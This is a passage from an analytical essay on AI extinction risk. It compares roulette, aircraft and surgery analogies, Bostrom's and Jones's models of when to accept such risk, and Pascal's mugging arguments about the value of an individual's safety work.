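| 100 | about 1 in 80 million | 5% | 97% |

Whether AI development is one play of Russian roulette or many depends partly on what the 3% refers to. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the total probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, however many AI systems people build before then. Anyone who applies that 3% to each new system is counting the same risk many times. If 20 major systems shared the risk equally, each would carry about 0.15%.

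The number of plays depends partly on where the danger comes from. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models the arrival of superintelligence as a single launch, or one play. He concedes in a note that it may instead be a gradual process in which developers release better systems and businesses adopt them. If each advance brings a new danger, there are many plays, and their risks may differ. Evan Hubinger, who considers existing models low-risk and worries about later ones, expects something more like a game in which the player doesn't spin the cylinder again between pulls. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk then rises from one in six on the first pull to one in five on the second, and reaches certainty on the sixth.

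Several companies may also be playing at once. If six developers each created an independent 3% risk, the probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or 16.7%, about the same as in ordinary Russian roulette. But the risks are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods. A flaw that made one system dangerous might well affect the others, and if the methods were sound, most of the systems would probably be safe. If each company's risk is still 3%, this correlation makes the combined risk lower than 16.7%.

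### What the player gains

A sensible person would refuse to play Russian roulette whether the chance of death were one in six, one in 33 or one in a million, because there is nothing to gain by playing. Most of the comparison's persuasive force comes from this lack of benefit, so it can't show that a 3% risk is too high. The same reasoning would rule out any risk without a benefit, such as driving for no purpose.

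Once the player is offered a prize, the number of chambers matters a great deal. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a fair payment for playing would be about $1.7 million with six chambers, $300,000 at a 3% risk, and $10 with a million chambers. People accept risks of about one in a million all the time, for much less than their lives are worth to them.

AI developers do expect a prize. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, notes that the industry promises enormous advances in medical research and productivity. Sundin points out that in the survey behind the aircraft comparison, 559 respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average they gave 24% to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one, such as extinction, but the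 opening of the *New York Times* essay mentions only the danger.

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette for this reason and prefers one with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Defenders of the roulette comparison could answer that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence, or that people could get them later at a lower risk. That would be a good argument for waiting, but it needs evidence about what less capable AI can do and how quickly safety research can reduce the risk, which the roulette comparison doesn't provide.

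The aircraft comparison is better in this respect, since passengers want to get somewhere. But it still assumes a safer way to travel exists. Someone trapped on an island by a wildfire might sensibly board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing if staying would be more dangerous.

### Who holds the gun

In ordinary Russian roulette, the player chooses to risk their own life, but in Russell's version private companies risk everyone's. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he likewise accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The *New York Times* essay makes a similar change, first asking whether the reader would board the aircraft and then warning that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on it.

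The people running the companies would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But an executive who considers only the risk to their own life ignores the risk to everyone else. A 3% risk to one life costs $300,000, which the head of a large AI company could easily earn by taking that risk. The same risk to 8.3 billion people costs about $2.5 quadrillion.

Lowering the probability doesn't solve this problem. At a risk of 0.3%, the executive's own share would be $30,000 and everyone else's would still be about $250 trillion. The objection that nobody agreed to the risk also applies at both probabilities. These are much better reasons to worry about a 3% risk than its resemblance to a six-chamber revolver, and critics still have to answer them even if they think the true figure is lower.

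Another difference is that a roulette player can end the game by putting down the gun. Russell told AFP that he believes every head of a leading AI company wants to "disarm", but that investors would fire any who did so alone. He said some had told him this privately. If one company stopped, its competitors would probably continue, and the overall risk might hardly change. This is why Russell directs his criticism at governments, which could stop all the companies at once.

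### Separate deaths and a shared death

Extinction differs from other causes of death because it would kill everyone together, and even a revolver with 33 chambers leaves this out. If everyone on Earth played separately, each with a 3% chance of dying, about 249 million people would die. With so many independent games, the total would almost certainly be within 50,000 of that figure. The probability that everyone dies would be so small that writing it as a decimal would take more than 12 billion zeros.

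A single game could instead decide everyone's fate, with a 97% chance that nobody dies and a 3% chance that all 8.3 billion people do. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same as before.

A person could reasonably prefer the single game. In the separate games, someone with 100 friends and relatives would lose three of them on average and would have only a 5% chance of losing none, compared with 97% in the single game. The reason to prefer the separate games is that about eight billion people would survive them. The survivors could raise the orphans, run the hospitals and finish work the dead had begun, and there would be later generations.

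Some ways of measuring the risk hide this difference. Bostrom suggests in a note that p(doom) could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. On that definition, the certain death of 3% of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction have the same p(doom). This suits his paper, which considers only the interests of people alive today, but it would be a poor measure for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues.

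The difference also affects how reducing the risk saves lives. Gowers considers a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point. In the separate games, reducing everyone's risk by that amount would almost certainly leave about 8.3 million more people alive. In the single game, it would have a 99.9% chance of changing nothing and a 0.1% chance of saving everybody. A donor who wants to be confident of having helped someone would value the two reductions very differently, although the expected number of lives saved is the same.

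In his Slate Star Codex review of Ord's book, Scott Alexander instead imagines Adam and Eve considering a motorcycle race in the Garden of Eden. If either died, no one else would ever be born. If each had a 3% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.06, the same as for any two people in an equally dangerous race. But humanity would have about a 6% chance of ending with them.

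## Surgery instead of roulette: setting benefits against the risk

Many people expect large benefits from AI, whereas Russian roulette offers none. An expected-value calculation includes those benefits as well as the 249 million expected deaths from a 3% risk of extinction, so it can favour taking the risk. Bostrom examines this possibility in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. The paper surprised readers who knew him for arguing that even tiny reductions in extinction risk are worth millions of lives.

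### The heart patient

Bostrom replaces the roulette player with a patient who has advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. A bypass operation is much more likely to kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. The best choice depends partly on how the patient feels about risk and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available.

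The heart disease stands for ageing and the other causes of death, which together kill about 170,000 people a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

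The comparison depends on a person-affecting view, in which later generations don't count. Otherwise, it would matter that humanity normally outlives the people who die of old age. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

### The break-even risk

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and would have 1,400 years with it. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

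(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The 40 years is roughly global life expectancy (about 73) minus the age of a typical person (a little over 30). The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if their death rate always stayed at about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

A smaller benefit lowers the highest risk worth taking. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, launching would be worthwhile at a risk of up to 33%, or up to 67% if life also became twice as good.

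At a risk of 3%, a launch would break even if success raised the average person's life expectancy from 40 years to only 41.2 (40 divided by 0.97), a gain of 15 months. The required gain is about two months at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and eight years at the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette.

These are averages, so they don't show who benefits. If only one person in 1,100 got the 1,400 years and everyone else stayed at 40, the average would rise enough to offset a 3% risk. But that risk would cut everyone else's life expectancy from 40 years to 38.8.

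When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a commenter proposed a different deal that would kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as under a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies, so the two are equally good in the simple model. The commenter expects most people to find the deal horrible. But the gamble is even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the deal leaves survivors who could have descendants.

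Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be worse than letting a technology advance, and that the deal leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to object more to the deal than to the gamble. But they don't answer the point about descendants, which the person-affecting assumption excludes.

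### Now, later or never

Even if launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it, launching later might be better still. Few people want to rule it out forever. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

A more realistic alternative is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The cost is that people go on dying in the meantime, as the heart patient might while waiting for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, the launch that maximises life expectancy comes after t years, where

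t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before (1/40) and after (1/1,400) a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching now is best. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks. Most of the figures are Bostrom's, and those for 3% are calculated with his formula.

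| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 3% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 5.5 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

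The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. Waiting forever is best only when the risk is above 97% and nobody can lower it.

The best time to launch can still be very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time is after 9.4 years, when launching carries a 19% chance that everyone dies.

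If the starting risk of extinction is 3%, almost any delay loses more life than it saves. In the model, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Safety work that halved the extinction risk over that year would lower it by only 1.5 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than 54% of the remaining risk per year. Even eliminating the whole 3% would justify a delay of at most 15 months.

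These results overstate the deaths caused by a short delay, because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year regardless of age. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population, since most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With the actual death rate, a delay is worthwhile if safety work removes about 20% of the remaining risk per year, and eliminating a 3% risk is worth a wait of roughly four years. If safety improves by only 10% a year, launching at once is still best, but only up to a starting risk of about 6%, down from 19%.

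Waiting would also do less harm if treatments for ageing could be found without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would at the current rate of ageing. Commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models safety progress in great detail. If ordinary medicine is likely to produce them within a few decades, never building superintelligence is much less bad than the simple model implies, and so is a long delay.

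### Discounting, quality and caution

The 1,400 years count for less if people care less about distant benefits. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years of life expectancy worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years worth about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only up to a risk of 44%, instead of 97%. To offset a 3% risk, life expectancy would need to rise to 42.8 years instead of 41.2.

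If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the 44% limit would rise to 72%. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching immediately, because people could still improve their chances of reaching it by waiting. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the risk is above 34%, however good life would become.

Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon. If life would only be longer, impatience is a reason to wait, because most of the extra years are far away.

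Many people would also refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, Bostrom gives each additional year less value as life gets longer, at a rate taken from health economics. The effect is modest: with this adjustment and no discounting of future years, a 3% risk would require a life expectancy of 41.7 years, and the highest acceptable risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be 93%.

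Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), doubts that this describes what people want. He thinks the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but studies of how people value ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about lives of 1,400 years. A defender of the model could say that people are mistaken about what is good for them. Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it when it means accepting a high chance of killing everyone.

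Age and health also matter. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live to benefit from a later launch, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch, since sick, old and poor people have less to lose and more to gain. If a life of about 70 years were already full and further years added little, the young would have the most to lose and a longer delay would be better. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people get less out of old age today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

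### A pause at the end

Safety research may go faster once researchers have the actual system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from any pause before people use it widely. In one of his examples, the system already exists, and safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is zero if the starting risk is 1%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%.

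If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, building it quickly is often best in the model. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 5% risk and a system that would otherwise take 20 years to build, hurrying brings the best launch date forward by 19.7 years. This result depends heavily on the burst of safety progress after the system exists. Bostrom chose the rates of progress as illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

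Tests during the pause could help decide when to end it. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, and riskier systems are more likely to fail each test. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, though, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers become confident enough to launch sooner. Testing helps only if developers are willing to stop when a system fails.

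Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, move the work to secret or military projects, or last forever. Computing power could also keep growing in the meantime, making progress more sudden and dangerous when the pause ended. He thinks a leading developer could pause with fewer of these side effects by giving up some of its lead, but at present any lead is only a few months. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

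### Leaving out future people

Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom make a striking case for rapid development and then disown it when challenged. He also thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. Bostrom postponed the analysis that counts future generations, and Häggström fears that superintelligence may arrive before Bostrom gets to it. Häggström adds that the paper never mentions whether people would consent.

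Several LessWrong commenters made similar complaints. One asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Most politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, but in Bostrom's model it would count as no loss. The same commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had followed the model, they would have risked humanity's survival for a very slim chance of living forever.

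Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also thinks governments behave more as if they aimed to benefit their current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. When a commenter warned that others would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI, he agreed this was plausible.

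Some evidence supports Bostrom. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that most people, when asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But someone can care much less about future people than about living ones and still care about extinction.

Even a little concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In Bostrom's timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this extends the delay from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 3%, the same sacrifice allows a delay of almost five years, which lowers the risk to 1.8%.

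An earlier model, which someone posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 and Bostrom cites, leaves out individual lifespans and considers only whether humanity survives. Waiting is still costly, because nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity first, and superintelligence could protect people from such dangers. If this background risk is h a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to

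h / (h + r)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the highest AI risk worth accepting is about 1%. The model's creator was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. But with AI risk falling at that rate, accepting a 3% risk would require a background risk of about 0.33% a year, or 28% a century. Toby Ord's estimates imply only about 7% a century for existential catastrophes not caused by AI. On those numbers, developers should wait about 13 years, until the risk from AI falls from 3% to 0.7%.

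A government that feared for its own survival would accept more risk. If it thought war had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, it should launch AI at a risk of about 9%, far above what would be best for humanity. A new safety technique could therefore increase the danger by lowering the risk just enough for such a government to accept it.

As in Bostrom's timing model, a long delay is very different from never launching superintelligence. If humanity faces the same background risk every year forever, it will eventually die out, so launching at some point is better than never launching, no matter how dangerous AI is. This doesn't hold if people can reduce the other dangers without superintelligence.

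### How much risk is wealth worth?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from longer lives, but Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with wealth. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption of about $40,000. That multiple rises as people get richer.

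How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the previous one, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, an average American should never turn the AI on, because the growth rate divided by the risk is five, which is less than six.

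Jones also considers a one-time risk at the moment people adopt AI, and the table shows the highest such risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Utility added by each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
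|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

A 3% risk falls between the last two rows. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before, the risk is worth taking for growth alone. If each adds only a quarter as much, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify the risk, but doubling life expectancy does. Longer life matters so much because extinction would also take away years of life, and in Jones's model extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does.

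In this model, caring more about future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because more people stand to lose their lives. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation gains too. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, someone who wants to maximise total years lived should accept a risk of up to 50%.

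That conclusion depends on comparing adoption now with no adoption. If people could make AI safer first, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives, without the initial gamble. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations would apply only then. He also acknowledges that the calculations treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would disagree and accept less risk.

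Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds economic growth of 2% a year without AI. This reduces the benefit of running AI, and in one case it reduces the best length of time to run it from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for AI that produces 30% growth. The pause is usually a slight loss because it delays the growth. It is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either the pause achieves the larger reduction or the planner gives more weight to the future. But the possible gain, about 3.3% of the value of the future, is much larger than the possible loss of about 0.4%.

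Even people who agree on the probability of extinction may reasonably disagree about whether to take the risk. In Jones's model, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the last, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. That person should want to run the AI at a yearly risk of 2%, although the average American should not. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person.

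## Pascal's mugging and the chance of making a difference

Bostrom and Jones ask how much risk a patient, or a planner acting for everyone, should accept, but nobody is in that position. A researcher who joins a safety institute, or a donor who funds one, barely changes the probability of extinction. Critics say that people who justify such small contributions by pointing to the enormous stakes have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

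### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

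The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even a tiny chance that the claim is true can dominate an expected-value calculation. One respected way to set probabilities before seeing evidence is to assign lower ones to hypotheses that take longer to describe. But a short description can name a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction leaves a number that is, for practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3. He would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI built to reason this way would lack that instinct.

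*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal sensibly replies that such a large repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

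Pascal's original wager had an infinite reward, which gives critics an easy objection. Many possible gods could offer infinite rewards for incompatible beliefs, and infinities of the same size seem to cancel. The mugger's reward is finite, so if one action is even slightly more likely than another to save all those lives, expected-value reasoning favors it.

### Balfour's pint

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces the magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the vaccine will supposedly be ready in time.

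Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. Together they make one in a quadrillion. The stranger has brought copies of papers by Bostrom and others, which suggest that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, with a probability of 99%. That still leaves a tenth of a life. (The stranger calls this 200 days, but a tenth of a 20,000-day life is 2,000 days.)

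Nearly all the value of the pint comes from future people. The 8.3 billion people alive now have an average of 40 years left, and the pint saves them, in expectation, a combined total of about three hours of life. At Thorstad's figure of $100 per life-year for the best health charities, the same £2 would buy more than a week of life.

Once Pascal has paid, the stranger tells him that every action carries some risk of ending humanity. Driving to one grocery shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop's calming blue packaging might keep some future leader from a rash decision, so perhaps the risks balance. The stranger says they would have to balance exactly, because with so much at stake, even the smallest difference in risk outweighs the value of the groceries.

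### Is three percent too large to be a mugging?

In *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*, Bram Cohen compares the mugger to people who claim that AI will inevitably cause armageddon. If everyone paid con artists who said they were aliens in need, the con artists would soon take the whole world's output. Cohen would politely tell such a person that he would gladly help a real alien, and so must save his money until one arrives with evidence.

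The usual reply is that the probability isn't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is within ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and none said one in a sextillion. The post's own guess is 1%, about the share of Americans in prison or jail. People reason about chances of that size all the time.

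A commenter on the post thinks this doesn't address the objection made by critics of longtermism. The tiny probability they have in mind is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people, and, as Thorstad also argues, a high risk of extinction makes that chance even smaller. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on a vast future, but it doesn't apply to the 249 million expected deaths, which are all among people now alive.

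In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis defends acting on probabilities far below three percent. He suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least one in a million, because societies work hard to prevent risks of that size and most people consider this prudent. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one in a million flights has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash, but airlines still train every pilot for engine failure. The chance of an asteroid impact large enough to destroy civilisation is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

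Lewis accepts that some of these precautions may waste money. But those precautions would then fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so nobody would need a special rule against small probabilities to identify the waste.

### Thornley's coin

Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on government spending, thinks both sides of this dispute are looking at the wrong probability. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you say this sounds like a mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, since the probability of hell is 50%. The stranger's answer fails because the relevant probability is the tiny chance that handing over your wallet changes how the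 coin lands.

Nobody should hand over a wallet on that argument, because although the outcome is likely to be bad, the stranger is extremely unlikely to be able to change it. Likewise, a high p(doom) doesn't show that a career in AI safety is worthwhile. The relevant figure is the chance of making a difference, the probability that your action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

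Thornley believes the chance of making a difference is high enough, because the situation is still unsettled and any reader is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the big decisions. One commenter adds that politicians are fairly easy to meet and that neither American party has yet made AI its own issue.

Being close to powerful people shows that someone could have influence, but not how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four people in a chain has a 5% chance of persuading the next, and that a leader who is persuaded has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting extinction. The chance of making a difference is then about 1 in 160 million. These odds are far better than the stranger's but far worse than Lewis's one in a million, though the expected number of lives saved is still 52. People who want AI developed faster also have connections,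 which could offset some of this influence.

Several commenters pressed Thornley on this. One asked how likely one person was to make a difference, given everyone else working on the problem, and how high that chance had to be to justify devoting a career to it rather than taking a small precaution like wearing a seat belt. The post gives no figure. Another said that nobody holds the view Thornley attacks, because people who decline to fund AI safety already think their chance of influencing the outcome is too low. Thornley replied that the size of that chance was the right thing to argue about.

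A third commenter defended the usual reply in debates about public policy, where people generally assume that a government could reduce the risk from AI and disagree about how large the risk is. Thornley agreed. Citing a three percent risk is therefore a good answer to someone who says that governments are falling for a Pascal's mugging, but an incomplete answer for a student choosing a career.

### From the risk to one contributor

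An example with invented numbers shows how much smaller one person's chance of making a difference is than the total risk of extinction. Suppose the risk is 3%, a safety programme would reduce it by a tenth, and 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme over 40-year careers.

| Who or what acts | Chance of making a difference | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Something that removes the whole risk | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 249 million |
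| The programme | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 24.9 million |
| One contributor | 0.00003%, or 1 in 3.3 million | 2,490 |
| One contributor's work for one year | 1 in 133 million | 62 |

A contributor will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but the expected number of lives saved is still 2,490. Saving that many people through Thorstad's benchmark charities would cost about $10 million, if each had 40 years left to live, and few people can give that much.

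The result is no more reliable than its weakest assumption, that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If it removed a thousandth, each contributor would save 25 lives, and a well-paid professional could match that by donating $100,000. Lowering the risk to the superforecasters' 0.38% reduces the estimate less, to 315 lives. Dividing the lives saved equally among contributors may also overstate what a newcomer adds. If the programme's effect grew with the square root of its staff, one extra person would add only half the average, or about 1,250 lives.

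Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would raise the contributor's expected number of lives saved from 2,490 to three billion. The chance of making a difference would still be 1 in 3.3 million, so anyone who distrusts chances that small has no reason to be reassured by the larger total.

### Small shares of a large effort

The contributor's chance falls below Lewis's threshold, while the programme's is 3,000 times above it. Yudkowsky thinks the programme's chance is the relevant one. In an online exchange headed *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he argues that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each person or dollar will have only a tiny probability of making the difference. He would call the effort a Pascal's wager only if the whole of it had a tiny chance of success and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

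Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road. He estimates that failing to look both ways adds a risk of injury of about eight in a million each time. Someone who ignored every risk that small would never look, and over 70 years of daily crossings would have about an 18% chance of being hit. This is a problem for any theory that tells people to disregard small probabilities. Lewis loosens the threshold, so that a risk is worth considering if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

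Voting has a similar structure. By one estimate that Lewis cites, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With ten million voters, it may be as low as 1 in 10 million. But if the better party would make each of those voters $1,000 better off, then even at those odds a vote for it has an expected value of $1,000 to all of them combined. A larger electorate makes the deciding vote less likely but the total benefit bigger, so the expected value of a vote stays roughly the same.

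Commenters on Thornley's post doubted the comparison with voting. They argued that a vote helps to keep democracy going even when it doesn't change the result, and that it adds to a total that politicians watch. A vote also counts for the candidate the voter chose, whereas a safety researcher can't be sure whether the work will help or do harm.

Combining many people's small chances doesn't always produce a larger one. If a million drinkers each bought Balfour's pint, the probability that they saved humanity would still be no more than one in a billion, because all the pints depend on the same plague. By contrast, the 10,000 contributors have a joint chance of 1 in 333, which they would lose if each refused because they considered one share negligible.

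The joint probability can also be hard to establish. Yudkowsky discussed a talk supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety organisation he co-founded. The talk gave an 80% probability to AI eventually arriving, 80% to it killing everyone if nobody made it safe, 40% to people managing to make it safe, and 30% to current work being the reason they succeeded. The product is 7.7%. Yudkowsky disputed some of the inputs but thought that sane people act on a 7% chance of a large payoff, as people who start internet companies do.

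A critic in the exchange answered that a donor needs a different final figure: the probability that humanity survives with this organisation and dies without it. No donor is 30% confident of that. If the figure were 1 in 1,000, the product would fall to about 1 in 3,900. Yudkowsky had said that he does not take on long-term projects for odds as low as 1 in 2,000, so by his own standard a product that low would rule the project out.

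### When the same work might do harm

A contribution might also raise the risk, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up a race between developers. A commenter on Thornley's post observed that most people in the field believe some respected projects are making extinction more likely, but that they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

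The contributor in the example has a 3 in 10 million chance of averting extinction. If the same work also has a 2 in 10 million chance of causing it, the expected benefit falls from 2,490 lives to 830. If the chance of causing it is 3 in 10 million, the expected benefit is zero, and at 4 in 10 million the result is a net expected loss of 830 lives. Even a tiny chance of harm can therefore cancel the benefit if it is about as large as the chance of helping. Raising the number of lives at stake doesn't change this, because it increases the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same factor.

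### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a more general version of this worry cluelessness. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The short delay this causes, like a large change in policy, affects which children are born, and what those children do will almost certainly matter more than the help did.

The good and bad effects of an action don't cancel out. If an action has a million later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the numbers of good and bad effects will differ by about 800 on average, and this difference grows with the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

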